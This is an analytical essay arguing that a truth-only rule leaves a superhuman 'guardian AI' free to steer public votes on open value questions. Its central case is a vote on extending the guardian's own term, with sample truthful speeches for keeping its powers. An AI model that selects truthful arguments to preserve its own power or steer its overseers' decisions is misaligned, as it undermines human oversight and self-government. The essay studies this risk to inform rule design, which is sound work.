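# Truthful Steering on Open Value Questions and the Limits of a Truth-Only Rule for a Guardian AI

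## Guardian AIs, truth-only rules and the argument from open questions

A guardian AI is a hypothetical AI, more capable than any human, with a limited mandate. The mandate is usually to prevent catastrophes such as engineered pandemics or the release of a more dangerous AI, and its designers intend it to leave other choices to people. A system strong enough to stop every catastrophe is probably strong enough to control everything else too, so anyone who proposes one has to explain what would keep it within its mandate. One answer is a truth-only rule, under which the guardian may influence people's choices only by telling them the truth, never by force, threats or lies.

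The argument from open questions holds that a truth-only rule restrains the guardian less than it seems to. Facts do not settle every dispute about what is good or what ought to be done, and where they leave a question open, a skilled speaker can often make an honest case for several answers. A guardian that is free to choose which honest case to make has some influence over the answer people reach.

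### Goertzel's AI Nanny

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), set out a detailed design for a guardian. He worried that advancing technology lets ever smaller groups do ever more damage. He also wanted time to prepare for the Singularity, the point at which machines improve so quickly that nobody can predict the outcome. His "AI Nanny" would stand about as far above people in intelligence as people stand above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a huge force of robots. Its built-in goals would include these:

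- not to change its own goals, and not to raise its own intelligence quickly
- to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years
- to help end disease, involuntary death and shortages of basic goods
- to stop any technology that would threaten its ability to do the rest
- not to do things whose results a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew beforehand
- to stay open to thoughtful people's suggestions that it has misread its goals

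Goertzel chose the word "nanny" because a nanny looks after children while they grow up and then leaves, but the departure of his AI Nanny is less certain. He admits that the figure of 200 years is arbitrary, and he suggests launching the Nanny again for another couple of centuries if the hard problems are still unsolved by then, perhaps with a different condition for giving up control. In a later journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), he also allows for a version that holds off the Singularity permanently. So somebody may have to decide whether the guardian should go while it is still in place.

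According to the wiki entry *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that building a safe Nanny would require solving most or all of the problems of building a "Friendly" AI, one that reliably serves human interests. Goertzel's case assumes that a Nanny would be much easier to build than a Friendly AI. He later argued for faster, decentralised development of AI in Shapira's interview *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*.

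The clause about a strong majority looks like the main democratic safeguard on the list, but it depends on public opinion, which argument can change. Goertzel puts no number on "strong majority". Suppose it means two thirds, and 70 per cent of people oppose keeping the Nanny for another century. The clause then forbids the extension. If the Nanny talks four people in every hundred out of their opposition, the clause no longer applies, even though 66 per cent still oppose the extension. The clause might also block the persuasion campaign itself, since that is an action too, and a strong majority might oppose it if they knew about it beforehand. But people seldom object to hearing true arguments in public, and a campaign that the Nanny announced in advance and kept strictly factual would probably pass.

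### Why allow only the truth

Goertzel's list contains no rule about speech, so apart from the majority clause, nothing stops the Nanny from lying to reduce opposition. A truth-only rule fills that gap. Force and threats take a decision away from people, and a lie leaves them to decide on false information. True information seems to leave the decision with them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, makes a similar distinction between persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation, which bypasses that process by deceiving them. Requiring the guardian to stay silent would be safer still, but would prevent it from warning anyone.

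Truth rules also have a practical attraction, because investigators can test an AI for overt lies more easily than they can test a human. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes this point and proposes a duty not to lie for AI agents, which would withhold an answer where necessary. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) notes that honesty is central to the character Anthropic wants for its model Claude, and that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues that training advanced AI systems to be honest can make them safe. Evans and colleagues, whose 2021 work the paper discusses, distinguish honesty, where a system believes what it states, from truthfulness, where what it states is true. A truth-only rule could require either or both. *Honesty and Its Limits* rejects their definition of honesty as too simple and defends a more demanding one.

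### What a prohibition leaves over

AI safety researchers have a general reason to distrust rules that forbid things. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on the AI alignment website Arbital, describes a pattern in which designers penalise something bad that a system is about to do, and the system moves to the most similar option that the penalty does not cover. In the entry's example, an AI with the goal of making people happy plans to give them heroin. The programmers penalise heroin, then the other drugs on the prohibited list, then forced drugging by any machine. The AI then considers paying humans to do the drugging. After one more patch, it starts to plan an advertising campaign to get people to take heroin voluntarily.

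The entry lists three preconditions. The system has to choose actions for their consequences, or use some other search that finds a substitute when a rule blocks its first choice. The domain has to be too rich for designers to list every substitute, which is true of the real world but not of tic-tac-toe. The designers also have to lack an exact specification of what they value, because otherwise they could tell the system to avoid anything of low value.

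A guardian that wants to keep its powers but may use neither force nor lies seems to fit the pattern, since truthful argument is the nearest option left. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied in the comments that nobody is likely to build a system that maximises a goal subject to ad hoc penalties, because the approach looks "totally doomed". In his view, sensible designers would avoid maximising an explicitly defined goal at all. The reply to him was that the real disagreement may be over whether advanced systems will end up maximising something over a rich space of options whatever their designers intend, and that Christiano's preferred design, an agent guided by human approval, would probably do so once someone worked out the details. Christiano's point is a reason not to rely on a truth-only rule to contain a guardian with bad goals. It is a weaker objection to the argument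 from open questions, which requires only a guardian with a mild leaning and a free choice of what to say, not a relentless maximiser.

### A guardian with an end date

Suppose a guardian has kept the world free of catastrophes for several decades. The treaty that created it requires it to return its powers to human governments on an agreed date, whereas Goertzel's Nanny would hand over to a more intelligent AI. The date is two years away, and some people want to change the treaty. A vote will decide whether to take the powers back on time, extend the guardian's term by twenty years, or take most of the powers back and leave it only the job of watching over dangerous pathogens and rival AI systems. The guardian is allowed to argue truthfully about which option is best, but not to influence the vote in any other way.

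Suppose also that everybody accepts the same forecasts. Over the next twenty years, the chance of a global catastrophe is 1 per cent if the guardian keeps all its powers and 3 per cent if it gives them all up, with the narrow watch somewhere in between. Human institutions have lost some of their competence under its protection and will lose more if it stays. These figures are invented, and real forecasts would be far less certain, but assuming them removes the factual dispute. The remaining question is whether lowering the risk by two percentage points is worth another twenty years of dependence.

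### The argument in five premises

A value question asks what is good, what is right or what ought to be done, including which policy to adopt. It is contested if informed people disagree about it, which they can do even when it has a definite answer. It is open if the facts and the shared standards of reasoning leave more than one answer defensible. An open question is indeterminate if they rule out no answer at all. The handover question can be open without being indeterminate, since nobody could defend extending the guardian's term on the ground that twenty is a lucky number.

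With these terms the argument runs as follows. Each premise needs a different kind of check.

1. Some value questions are open. To check this for the handover, one needs a test that separates open questions from merely contested ones.
2. On an open question, more than one outcome is reachable. An outcome is reachable if at least one case for it uses only true statements and admissible weightings, which are ways of ranking or weighing values that a reasonable, informed person could hold. The check is to try to construct the cases and see which outcomes have none.
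3. The case people hear affects what they choose, and the guardian can foresee the effect. The evidence here is partly theoretical, about how far true statements can move a careful listener. It is partly experimental, from trials in which speakers argue both sides and from measurements of what a truth requirement costs a persuader.
4. The guardian prefers some reachable outcomes to others, and the preference influences which case it makes. An observer who wants to check this has to tell steering from advice.
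5. The truth-only rule governs whether statements are true and leaves the choice among truthful cases free. That depends on what the rule demands of statements about value, and on whether its drafters add anything to it.

The conclusion is that the guardian can push people towards the reachable outcome it prefers without breaking the rule. This is truthful steering, in which a speaker chooses which truthful case to make based on the outcome they want.

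Let *T* be the set of cases the rule allows, *P(o | c)* the probability that people choose outcome *o* after hearing case *c*, and *u(o)* the value the guardian places on *o*. A guardian that steers as hard as it can makes the case in *T* with the largest sum of *P(o | c) × u(o)* over all outcomes. The truth-only rule makes *T* smaller but does not change *u*. Suppose the extension has a 60 per cent chance of winning if the guardian argues from safety and a 35 per cent chance if it argues from self-government. A guardian that wants to stay will make the first case and one that wants to leave will make the second, so the guardian's preference controls 25 percentage points of the probability. If every case in *T* gave the outcomes the same probabilities, that preference would have no effect, and the rule would be as strong as its supporters hope.

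The forum post *Optimisation in manipulating humans* proposes a similar standard. It calls a process by which an AI learns what people value "honest" if the values those people end up with do not depend sensitively on the AI's initial values.

Premise 4 does not require a selfish guardian. Goertzel answered the fear that his Nanny would become a dictator by saying that "power corrupts" describes human psychology and need not hold for machines. He may be right, but his Nanny also has a mandate to end disease and involuntary death, and a guardian pursuing that mandate has a strong reason to favour the option with the lower risk of catastrophe. Even if it argued for the extension out of concern for the people it protects, it would still be choosing its arguments to get a result. *Risks from AI persuasion* raises the possibility that the bigger danger from persuasive technology comes after researchers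 have solved alignment in some narrow sense, if people are not yet philosophically competent enough to cope with such persuasive systems.

### Earlier statements of the worry

Versions of the argument appeared on the forum LessWrong well before language models could debate seriously. In *New circumstances, new values?* (2017), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong observed that people accept a pleasant ten-minute conversation but object strongly to brainwashing, and asked what happens when the two are the same thing. His *Hacking humans* (2017) drew several objections from commenters, mostly that charismatic people and political movements have always changed minds. Armstrong replied that whether we accept a method of persuasion depends partly on how well it works. A quiet twenty-minute chat is acceptable because it usually changes little, but an AI might use one to achieve the results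 of brainwashing.

Armstrong also gave a formal test for any condition placed on an AI. If the AI can still convince any human of any belief, the condition does not constrain it, and the process is unlikely to track the truth. Truthfulness probably passes this test, since many beliefs can't be well supported using only true statements. But he noted that a condition may pass the test and still be inadequate. A rule could exclude nearly every false belief and still leave the guardian free to choose among the three options in the handover vote.

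Armstrong's essay *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* comes closest to the full argument. It describes many of our values as "underdetermined" and concludes that a sufficiently powerful agent could steer them by controlling the circumstances in which they form. It opens with a 1950 survey of Americans. When pollsters first asked whether "communist" journalists should be allowed to report freely from the United States, 36 per cent agreed, and 66 per cent then agreed that American journalists should be allowed to report freely from the USSR. When the pollsters reversed the order, 90 per cent approved of the American journalists and 73 per cent of the communist ones. Support for the communist journalists doubled without anyone stating a falsehood. This is good evidence for premise 3 but weaker evidence for premise 1, because the respondents might have settled on one answer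 if they had thought longer. As the essay observes, people change most easily on issues they have thought about least.

Present AI systems are already skilled at persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, ran four experiments in which AI systems persuaded people more reliably than professional canvassers and world championship debaters did. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, judges that this lead probably does not yet hold outside the laboratory. A superhuman guardian would presumably be more persuasive than either finding suggests, and could be so without tricks. Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, points out that an AI can look for actions that benefit both itself and its listener, then present true evidence of the listener's benefit. Binder treats such rational persuasion as a lower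 bound on how persuasive an AI could be. In the handover vote, the guardian might look for a form of extension that most voters would be glad to have.

### Lying, paltering, coercion and steering

The handover vote also shows how truthful steering differs from lying and coercion, which a truth-only rule is meant to stop. The guardian would be lying if it reported a terrorist plot it had made up, and it would be coercing cities if it threatened to stop protecting those that voted against it, even if the threat were sincere.

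Paltering, which means using true statements to create a false belief about a fact, is harder to spot. Suppose the guardian announces that it stopped forty attempts to build a pathogen last year, but leaves out that human agencies had already found thirty-eight of them. The number is correct, but voters conclude that they would have been defenceless without the guardian. A rule against false sentences would allow this, but *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces honesty guidelines for Claude that also bar false impressions created by "technically true statements" or selective emphasis. The guidelines expressly allow the model to change people's minds by sharing evidence and giving well-reasoned arguments.

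Truthful steering can satisfy even the broader rule. Suppose the guardian publishes the forecasts in full, including the thirty-eight cases and the decline of human institutions. It then argues that a generation has no right to triple a risk that its children will share, but doesn't mention those children's right to govern themselves. Every voter who hears the speech has the facts right. Some may still wrongly conclude that there is no good argument for leaving. Whether the guardian has deceived them depends on whether that conclusion counts as a belief about a fact.

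## Deciding what the rule demands of statements about value

The people who draft a truth-only rule have to decide how much it forbids besides false sentences, and whether it covers sentences about what people ought to do. To see what difference these decisions make, suppose that the guardian in the handover vote has drafted this speech:

> Last year I stopped forty attempts to build a pathogen, and human agencies noticed none of them. Within ten years, someone will try to build a dangerous rival AI. If I leave on time, the risk of a global catastrophe triples. You ought to extend my term.

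Human agencies had already found thirty-eight of the forty attempts. The guardian privately estimates a 60 per cent chance of a rival AI project. The agreed forecasts show the risk tripling.

### A ladder of truth rules

The drafters can choose from at least five requirements, and each one they add makes the rule stricter.

1. The guardian makes no false statements.
2. It creates no false impressions about facts, even by means of true statements.
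3. It expresses only as much confidence as the evidence supports.
4. It answers questions fully when people ask them.
5. It offers only reasons that it accepts itself.

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) made the first detailed proposal for rules of this kind in *Truthful AI*, recommending that the rules first target false statements. Their basic rule does not depend on why a system made a statement or how a listener reacts, and it almost always allows the system to stay silent. They would rather test whether a statement is true than whether the system believes it, for several reasons. Nobody has a reliable way to tell what an arbitrary AI believes. A large system can also mislead people without any identifiable part of it stating something it disbelieves, much as a company can mislead customers through a spokesperson who trusts what colleagues have told her. Finally, if a system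 may state only what it believes, it has an incentive to start believing any falsehood it would gain by stating.

Since nobody knows the whole truth, the proposed rule forbids "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that an AI system of the day could have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. In the guardian's speech, the rule allows "I stopped forty attempts to build a pathogen", which is true, but forbids the claim that human agencies noticed none of the attempts.

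On its own, that sentence is still paltering. Under a rule against false impressions, the guardian must also say that human agencies had already found most of the forty. Evans and colleagues count avoiding false impressions as part of "broad truthfulness", along with being clear, well calibrated and open about the limits of one's knowledge. They want AI systems to have all these qualities, but consider broad truthfulness too vague to set precise standards by.

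Developers have been more willing to write it into the guidance for their own models. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, says that by default they should not mislead people, either by making untrue statements or by deliberately withholding information that would materially change a user's understanding of the truth. Anthropic has similar guidelines against selective emphasis. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a formal framework for model behaviour, but also calls it "a target" and does not claim that the company's models already meet it perfectly.

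Developers and users can override OpenAI's default with an explicit instruction. In one Model Spec example, a chatbot correctly obeys its developer by answering that it isn't sure whether it runs on GPT-4. A guardian's rule could hardly copy this exception, because whoever had the authority to instruct the guardian could then order it to lie to voters.

The speech also states flatly that somebody will try to build a rival AI within ten years. Nobody can yet show that this is false, and the guardian thinks it more likely true than not. But Evans and colleagues point out that a statement more than 50 per cent likely to be true can still be unacceptable if its wording suggests much more confidence than it deserves. A rule about confidence would require the guardian to say "probably" or give the probability.

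One way to check compliance with such a rule is to measure calibration. When a well-calibrated speaker gives statements a probability of 60 per cent, about 60 per cent of them turn out to be true. But in an example from *Truthful AI*, a system assigns a probability of 90 per cent to ten statements, nine clearly true and one clearly false. It is perfectly calibrated, although it has misled people badly about the false one. Similarly, a guardian with decades of accurate warnings could tell a single falsehood just before the vote with little effect on its record. The drafters therefore need to check each important statement as well as overall calibration.

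"The risk of a global catastrophe triples" is accurate, but some voters will not realise that it rises to only 3 per cent. If they ask, a system bound by a rule requiring full answers must give them both numbers. Evans and colleagues rely heavily on such follow-up questions, which they call "truthfulness amplification". They admit that a system restricted to easily verified facts could still cherry-pick among them. To counter this, they suggest that users ask the system whether a day of independent research would change their minds, or whether it chose a statement to convince them of something.

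The question about a day's research usually has a useful answer on a factual matter, but in the handover vote the true answer may be that it depends on which arguments the voter reads first. Asking the guardian whether it chose a statement to convince people is more promising. However, without reliable tools for inspecting an AI's workings, evaluators can check its answer only against indirect evidence, such as whether its other behaviour is consistent with that answer.

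The duty to answer also needs an exception, because a voter might ask how to make one of the forty pathogens. In such cases, OpenAI ranks refusing above a lie of omission, a lie of omission above an outright lie, and an outright lie above revealing the protected information. It permits lies because a determined questioner could piece together a secret from the pattern of refusals. A guardian under a truth-only rule could not lie, so it would have to refuse many harmless questions as well. Voters might then struggle to tell whether a refusal protects them or the guardian's campaign.

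A rule of sincerity, the last on the ladder, would let the guardian mention the tripled risk only if it regards the extra risk as a reason to extend its term. Current developers do not impose this rule on arguments that users request. OpenAI wants its models to write a case for limiting city buildings to three storeys if asked. Anthropic's guidelines for Claude apply to sincere assertions and exempt a persuasive essay written on request, since both sides know that the essay need not give the model's own view. That exemption would not cover a guardian that addresses voters on its own behalf, so its drafters might well want a stricter rule.

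### Can "you ought to extend my term" be false?

Evans and colleagues use a deliberately minimal account of truth, which they hope is compatible with a range of philosophical theories. On this account, "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. Likewise, the speech's last sentence, "you ought to extend my term", is true if and only if the voters ought to extend the guardian's term. That is correct, but an evaluator cannot use it to check whether the sentence is true.

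Whether the rule applies to the sentence depends on metaethics, the study of what moral statements mean and whether anything makes them true, and on how the rule is worded. Under the formal definition in *Truthful AI*, a perfectly truthful system states something only if it is true. The paper's definition in words requires the system to avoid stating falsehoods. The two definitions are equivalent for ordinary factual sentences, but only the second allows the system to state a sentence that is neither true nor false.

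| View | What it holds about "you ought to extend my term" | "State nothing false" | "State only truths" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | It is true or false whatever anyone thinks | Permits it if true, forbids it if false | Permits it if true, forbids it if false |
| Expressivism | It expresses an attitude and is neither true nor false | Ignores it | Forbids it |
| Error theory | It claims a moral fact, and there are none, so it is false | Forbids it | Forbids it |
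| Relativism | It is true or false by somebody's standards | Permits it if those standards favour extension | Permits it if those standards favour extension |

The rule restricts statements about value most under moral realism, but evaluators have no agreed way to look up the moral facts. They would have to ask whether the sentence is unacceptably likely to be false, and on the handover they would disagree. For disputed factual questions, such as how minimum wages affect employment, *Truthful AI* suggests penalising overconfident claims and allowing any claim that comes with enough doubt. If the drafters treat moral disputes the same way, the guardian would be allowed to say, "It seems to me that you ought to extend my term, though many informed people disagree," or to say the opposite with the same caveat.

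For an expressivist, the sentence is closer to a cheer than to a report, so a rule against falsehoods allows it, even though it bears more directly on the vote than anything else in the speech. A rule that allows only truths forbids it, but also forbids the guardian from saying that genocide is wrong. Some expressivists, known as quasi-realists, hold that people can properly call moral sentences true, because doing so endorses them again. This fits the minimal account of truth well, but it makes the rule harder to enforce. An evaluator who called the guardian's sentence false would be expressing opposition to the extension, which is something like casting another vote.

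Error theorists, most famously the philosopher J. L. Mackie, think that people use moral sentences to describe moral facts, but that no such facts exist. On their view, the rule is neutral in forbidding the guardian to tell voters either that they ought to extend its term or that they ought to end it. But the rule would still let the guardian say, "You have no moral duty to take my powers back", which is true if nobody has a moral duty to do anything. Most voters would take this as an argument for the extension. A rule against false impressions might require the guardian to add that they have no moral duty to extend its term either.

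Under relativism, what the rule permits depends on whose standards determine whether a value statement is true. If the speaker's standards do, a guardian that values safety above everything speaks truly when it tells people to extend its term, and one that values self-government more speaks truly when it tells them not to. The rule would therefore let a guardian steer people towards whichever verdict matched its own values. If the listener's standards count instead, the same sentence is true for one voter and false for another. A guardian that talked to voters one at a time could urge the extension on those whose values favour it and say nothing to the rest.

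OpenAI guides its assistant on moral questions without relying on a theory of moral truth. Under its Model Spec, the assistant should present relevant context on most moral questions without taking a stance, but state clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong. The distinction depends on whether a question involves real moral ambiguity or a valid opposing view. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an August 2026 update that clarified how models should treat false or unsupported premises and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. None of the listed changes concerns moral claims.

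The drafters of a guardian's rule could take that approach and forbid any unqualified "ought" about the handover. This is the cautious choice because it doesn't rely on any of the four theories. It would remove the last sentence of the speech, but the guardian could still make the same case in another form.

### Putting the value in the condition

The guardian might say, "If you care most about safety, these forecasts favour extending my term." "Favour" here means only that the extension does better on safety, which the forecasts are enough to establish. The guardian does not assert that safety matters most, or that anybody ought to do anything. A realist and an error theorist can both accept the sentence as true. An expressivist can treat it as a description, and a relativist can find the relevant standard stated in it.

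The rival sentence is "If you care most about governing yourselves, the decline of your institutions favours taking my powers back on time." It is true in the same way. The two sentences do not contradict each other, because they start from different conditions.

Let *w* be the largest increase in catastrophe risk, in percentage points, that a voter would accept to avoid another twenty years of dependence. Taking the powers back on time adds 2 percentage points. If we leave aside the option of a narrow watch, the extension is better for a voter with *w* < 2, and ending the term is better for a voter with *w* > 2. The forecasts contain no information about *w*, so a voter with a *w* of 1 and a voter with a *w* of 4 can agree on every figure and still vote differently. A truth rule can make the guardian report the threshold of 2 correctly, but it can't determine which side of the threshold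 voters should be on.

The conditional form helps voters because it states the guardian's assumption about their values openly, so they can reject it. Someone who hears "you ought to extend my term" has to work out what that assumption is. The guardian still chooses which conditional to say, though, and can use the condition itself to help persuade voters. "If you care whether your children live" names a value that nobody will disown and hints that people on the other side do not share it. A rule against false impressions might forbid that hint, but it would not forbid the plain version about safety, which contains no such hint.

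OpenAI's rule about withheld information might go slightly further. It is arguably a fact about the debate that reasonable, informed people can defend ending the guardian's term, and voters who did not know this would understand their choice differently. If so, a guardian that argues only from safety is withholding something material and has to acknowledge a serious case on the other side. This would keep voters from leaving a one-sided speech thinking no such case existed. But the guardian could meet the requirement in one sentence and spend the rest of the speech on safety.

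### Whether sincerity would stop the steering

A critic could answer that this overlooks the rule of sincerity. Someone who may offer only reasons they accept cannot argue for safety one day and self-government the next, depending on which result they want. Their arguments have to follow their convictions, which people do not choose at will, and the same should be true of a guardian.

This is a serious objection, and a sincerity rule would stop some forms of steering. A guardian that thought self-government worthless could not praise it to win votes, and one that thought two percentage points too small to matter could not use them to frighten people. But such a guardian could still sincerely accept the conditional "if you care most about safety, the forecasts favour extending my term". The drafters could close this gap by letting the guardian appeal to a value only if it gives that value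 some weight itself.

But a thoughtful guardian would probably accept reasons on both sides, as most voters do. It can believe that a lower risk of catastrophe is a reason to extend its term and that self-government is a reason to end it. Suppose it sincerely accepts five reasons for extending its term and five for ending it. It could build a speech from any of the 1,023 possible selections of these ten reasons. Of these selections, 31 contain only reasons for extending and another 31 only reasons for ending. Every line of each speech would be sincere, and the rule does not restrict which one the guardian picks.

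The guardian may also be undecided, judging the two cases evenly matched, and still want the extension, perhaps because of its mandate. Wanting an outcome is different from judging that other people ought to choose it. It can then argue either case without going against any conviction. If voters ask for its overall view, it has to say it has none, and they may well take that as a sign that it is impartial.

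The drafters could respond with a stricter version, under which the guardian would argue only for the outcome it judges best overall, and only with the reasons that convinced it. This would be an improvement, because an undecided guardian would have to stay out of the campaign, and one with a settled view could not switch sides to suit its audience. But a guardian that sincerely believes its term should continue could still campaign as hard as it liked, and its mandate makes that belief quite likely.

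Such a rule would also invite the problem that Evans and colleagues raise about honesty. If the guardian benefits from arguing for the extension, but may do so only if it judges the extension best, it has an incentive to reach that judgement. A convenient belief about pathogens would eventually run into contrary evidence, but the facts do not rule out a convenient answer to an open question, so there may be nothing to correct it. Evaluators would also need to know what the guardian really thinks, which is the difficulty that led Evans and colleagues to test statements for truth.

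Suppose the drafters settle on all five rules, with sincerity applied to each reason separately, and also forbid any unqualified "ought". The guardian revises its speech:

> Last year I stopped forty attempts to build a pathogen. Human agencies had already found thirty-eight of them. I think there is a 60 per cent chance that somebody will try to build a dangerous rival AI within ten years. Over the next twenty years, the forecast risk of a global catastrophe is 1 per cent if I stay and 3 per cent if I hand back all my powers. There is a serious case for ending my term, but if you care most about safety, these figures are a reason to extend it.

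The same guardian, under the same rules, could have written this:

> Last year human agencies found thirty-eight of the forty attempts to build a pathogen. The forecast risk of a global catastrophe over the next twenty years is 3 per cent if I hand back all my powers and 1 per cent if I stay. Your institutions have lost some of their competence under my protection, and they will lose more if I remain. There is a serious case for extending my term, but if you care most about governing yourselves, these facts favour ending it on time.

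Both speeches are accurate, and a guardian that gives some weight to safety and some to self-government could sincerely deliver either.

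## Judging whether a contested question is open

A voter who heard both versions of the guardian's speech might reply that the handover question has a right answer and that one version supports the wrong one. Disagreement alone does not prove her wrong, since astronomers once disagreed about whether the Earth moves, and that question had an answer. To show that the handover question is open, someone has to show that people would still disagree about it if they had good information and reasoned carefully.

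### The gap between "is" and "ought"

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morality move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. The usual lesson is that purely factual premises never entail a moral conclusion. For example, "the risk of a catastrophe triples if the guardian leaves" does not entail "you ought to extend its term". To reach that conclusion, a voter also needs a premise that no forecast contains, such as "two percentage points of extra risk are worse than twenty more years of dependence".

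Philosophers have proposed exceptions. John Searle argued that "Jones promised to pay Smith five dollars" entails that Jones ought to pay, because promising means placing oneself under an obligation. The handover involves something like a promise, since the treaty requires the guardian to return its powers on the agreed date. But the governments that made the treaty can amend it, and the vote is about whether they ought to. An argument like Searle's establishes at most a duty that holds until someone cancels it or other considerations outweigh it.

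Hume's gap is only a point about deduction and does not show that there are no moral truths, though it is sometimes taken to. Bread has a price even though nobody can deduce it from premises about the weather. The gap also does not make every value question open. "This water is poisoned" does not entail "you ought not to give it to children", but no sensible person rejects the missing premise. Whether a question is open depends on how many different premises a reasonable person could use to fill the gap.

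### A procedure for testing openness

The test has four steps.

1. List the factual premises on each side, including forecasts, and define their terms.
2. List the value premises that each side needs to reach its conclusion.
3. Settle the facts as far as possible, and drop every argument that relied on a mistake.
4. Go through the admissible weightings that remain, and note which answers come out best under at least one of them.

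Suppose one voter wants to extend the guardian's term because she has heard that the risk would otherwise rise to 30 per cent. Another wants to end it because he believes the guardian invented all forty pathogen plots. Once both learn the facts, neither has an argument left. If everyone in the dispute were like these two, the question would be contested but not open.

Other voters accept every figure and still disagree, because they differ in *w*, the extra risk they would accept to avoid another twenty years of dependence. Suppose every reasonable voter's *w* lies between 0.1 and 10 percentage points. Ending the term adds 2 points of risk, which is within that range, so reasonable voters could choose either option. If it added only 0.05 points, they would all end the term, and if it added 30, they would all extend it. In general, the choice is open when the extra risk falls between the lowest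 and highest reasonable *w*. Facts can therefore close a value question without implying any values, by showing that the extra risk is outside that range.

The procedure's weak point is the range, because nobody has a formula for its ends. One check is whether a voter's *w* is consistent with his other views. A voter with a *w* of 50 would accept roughly an even chance of global catastrophe to be rid of the guardian. If he also supports quarantines and seat-belt laws, which restrict freedom to prevent far smaller dangers, he needs to explain the difference. Such checks can rule out extreme values but are unlikely to narrow the range to a single number.

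Legal theorists have had a similar debate about whether the law leaves judges free to decide as they like. In *On the Indeterminacy Crisis*, Solum (1987) calls the law determinate in a case if only one result fits it, indeterminate if every imaginable result fits, and underdeterminate if only some of the imaginable results fit. Taken literally, the last definition also covers a case with a single acceptable result, so an open question must have at least two acceptable answers.

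Full indeterminacy is hard to defend. In an example from the Legal Theory Lexicon's *Indeterminacy* (2004), a man spends an afternoon at the beach, reading and talking with friends. Nobody could make a valid case that he has broken the Sherman Act, an American antitrust law. A critic could add a price-fixing conspiracy to the story, but would then be conceding that the original version had only one correct verdict. Ethics has easy cases too. No admissible weighting supports releasing the guardian's stock of pathogens to mark the end of its term.

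However, when the law clearly favours one side, both sides usually save money by settling, so the cases that go to trial are often ones where the law allows more than one result. The Legal Theory Lexicon calls this a plausible guess that still needs evidence, and notes that people also sue out of overconfidence or because the facts are unclear. Public votes probably have a similar bias, since questions with obvious answers are rarely put to a vote. A guardian that speaks mainly on questions people already dispute will therefore meet open questions more often than it would in a random sample of moral questions.

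### Where openness comes from

Isaiah Berlin argued that liberty, equality, security and other goods are all genuine values, that they conflict, and that they cannot be measured on a common scale. If he was right, a voter who compares safety with self-government cannot settle the question by measuring them more precisely.

Ruth Chang has developed a more precise version of this idea. She argues that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good, a relation she calls parity. Suppose a well-informed voter judges that extending the guardian's term is neither better nor worse than ending it. If the two options were equally good for her, a small improvement, such as shortening the extension by a week, should make extending the term the better option. Most people who find a choice this hard would still find it hard after such a change, which suggests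 that the options were never equal. Some philosophers reply that such options are incomparable, or that "better" is vague. On any of these accounts, the voter's *w* is more like a range than a single number, and the question can be open for one person as well as between two people.

John Rawls attributed lasting disagreement to what he called the burdens of judgment. Evidence is often complex and conflicting. People who agree about which considerations matter may still weigh them differently, partly because they have lived different lives. Concepts are vague, both sides often have different kinds of moral reasons, and no society has room for every value. Rawls meant this list to show how reasonable people can disagree in good faith. That is weaker than the claim that a question is open, because complex evidence, for instance, can cause people to miss an answer that exists.

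The guardian's mandate is to prevent catastrophes, and "catastrophe" is a vague word. The treaty might apply it to any event that kills ten million people, or only to one that kills a tenth of humanity. Nobody can discover the correct threshold by studying pandemics. The forecasts of 1 and 3 per cent depend on which threshold the forecasters use, so they can depend on a value judgement even though everyone treats them as facts.

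Attitudes to risk are another source of disagreement. A voter might score twenty self-governing years without a catastrophe at 100, twenty safe years under the guardian at 97, and a catastrophe at 0. If the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 99% under the guardian and 97% without it, extending the term scores an average of 0.99 × 97, or about 96, and ending it scores 0.97 × 100, or 97. A voter who goes by the average will therefore end the term. But Lara Buchak has argued that a rational person may give bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone would justify. A simple version of her rule squares the probability of avoiding the worst outcome. Extending the term then scores about 95.1 and ending it about 94.1, so a voter who follows this rule will extend it. Orthodox decision theorists consider the rule irrational. Until one side persuades the other, the shared standards of reasoning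 do not settle how cautious a voter should be.

### $1,000 of damage, a century away

Whether a policy with distant effects is worthwhile also depends on how much weight we give future people. Economists usually handle this with a discount rate. At a yearly rate *r*, damage of *D* dollars in *t* years counts as *D* / (1 + *r*)^*t* dollars today. At 1.4 per cent, $1,000 of damage a century away is worth about $249 now, and at 4.3 per cent it is worth about $15. Spending $100 today to prevent that damage is therefore worthwhile at the lower rate but not at the higher one.

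The lower rate comes from the review of climate economics that Nicholas Stern led for the British government in 2006. The higher one is a commonly quoted figure for the climate model of William Nordhaus, whose rate varies over time and between versions. Both economists relied on a formula that goes back to Frank Ramsey:

*r* = *δ* + *ηg*

Here *g* is the growth rate of consumption per person, which is a factual matter but hard to forecast. The term *δ* discounts well-being merely because it comes later. The term *η* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses importance as people get richer. Stern set *δ* at 0.1 per cent, to allow for the chance that humanity will no longer exist, and *η* at 1. In 2007 Nordhaus set *δ* at 1.5 per cent and *η* at 2 so that his model would match actual returns on investments.

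| Assumptions | *δ* | *η* | *g* | Rate | $1,000 in a century is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249 |
| Nordhaus's values, with 2% growth | 1.5% | 2 | 2.0% | 5.5% | $5 |
| Nordhaus's values, with Stern's growth | 1.5% | 2 | 1.3% | 4.1% | $18 |
| Stern's *δ* and growth, with Nordhaus's *η* | 0.1% | 2 | 1.3% | 2.7% | $70 |

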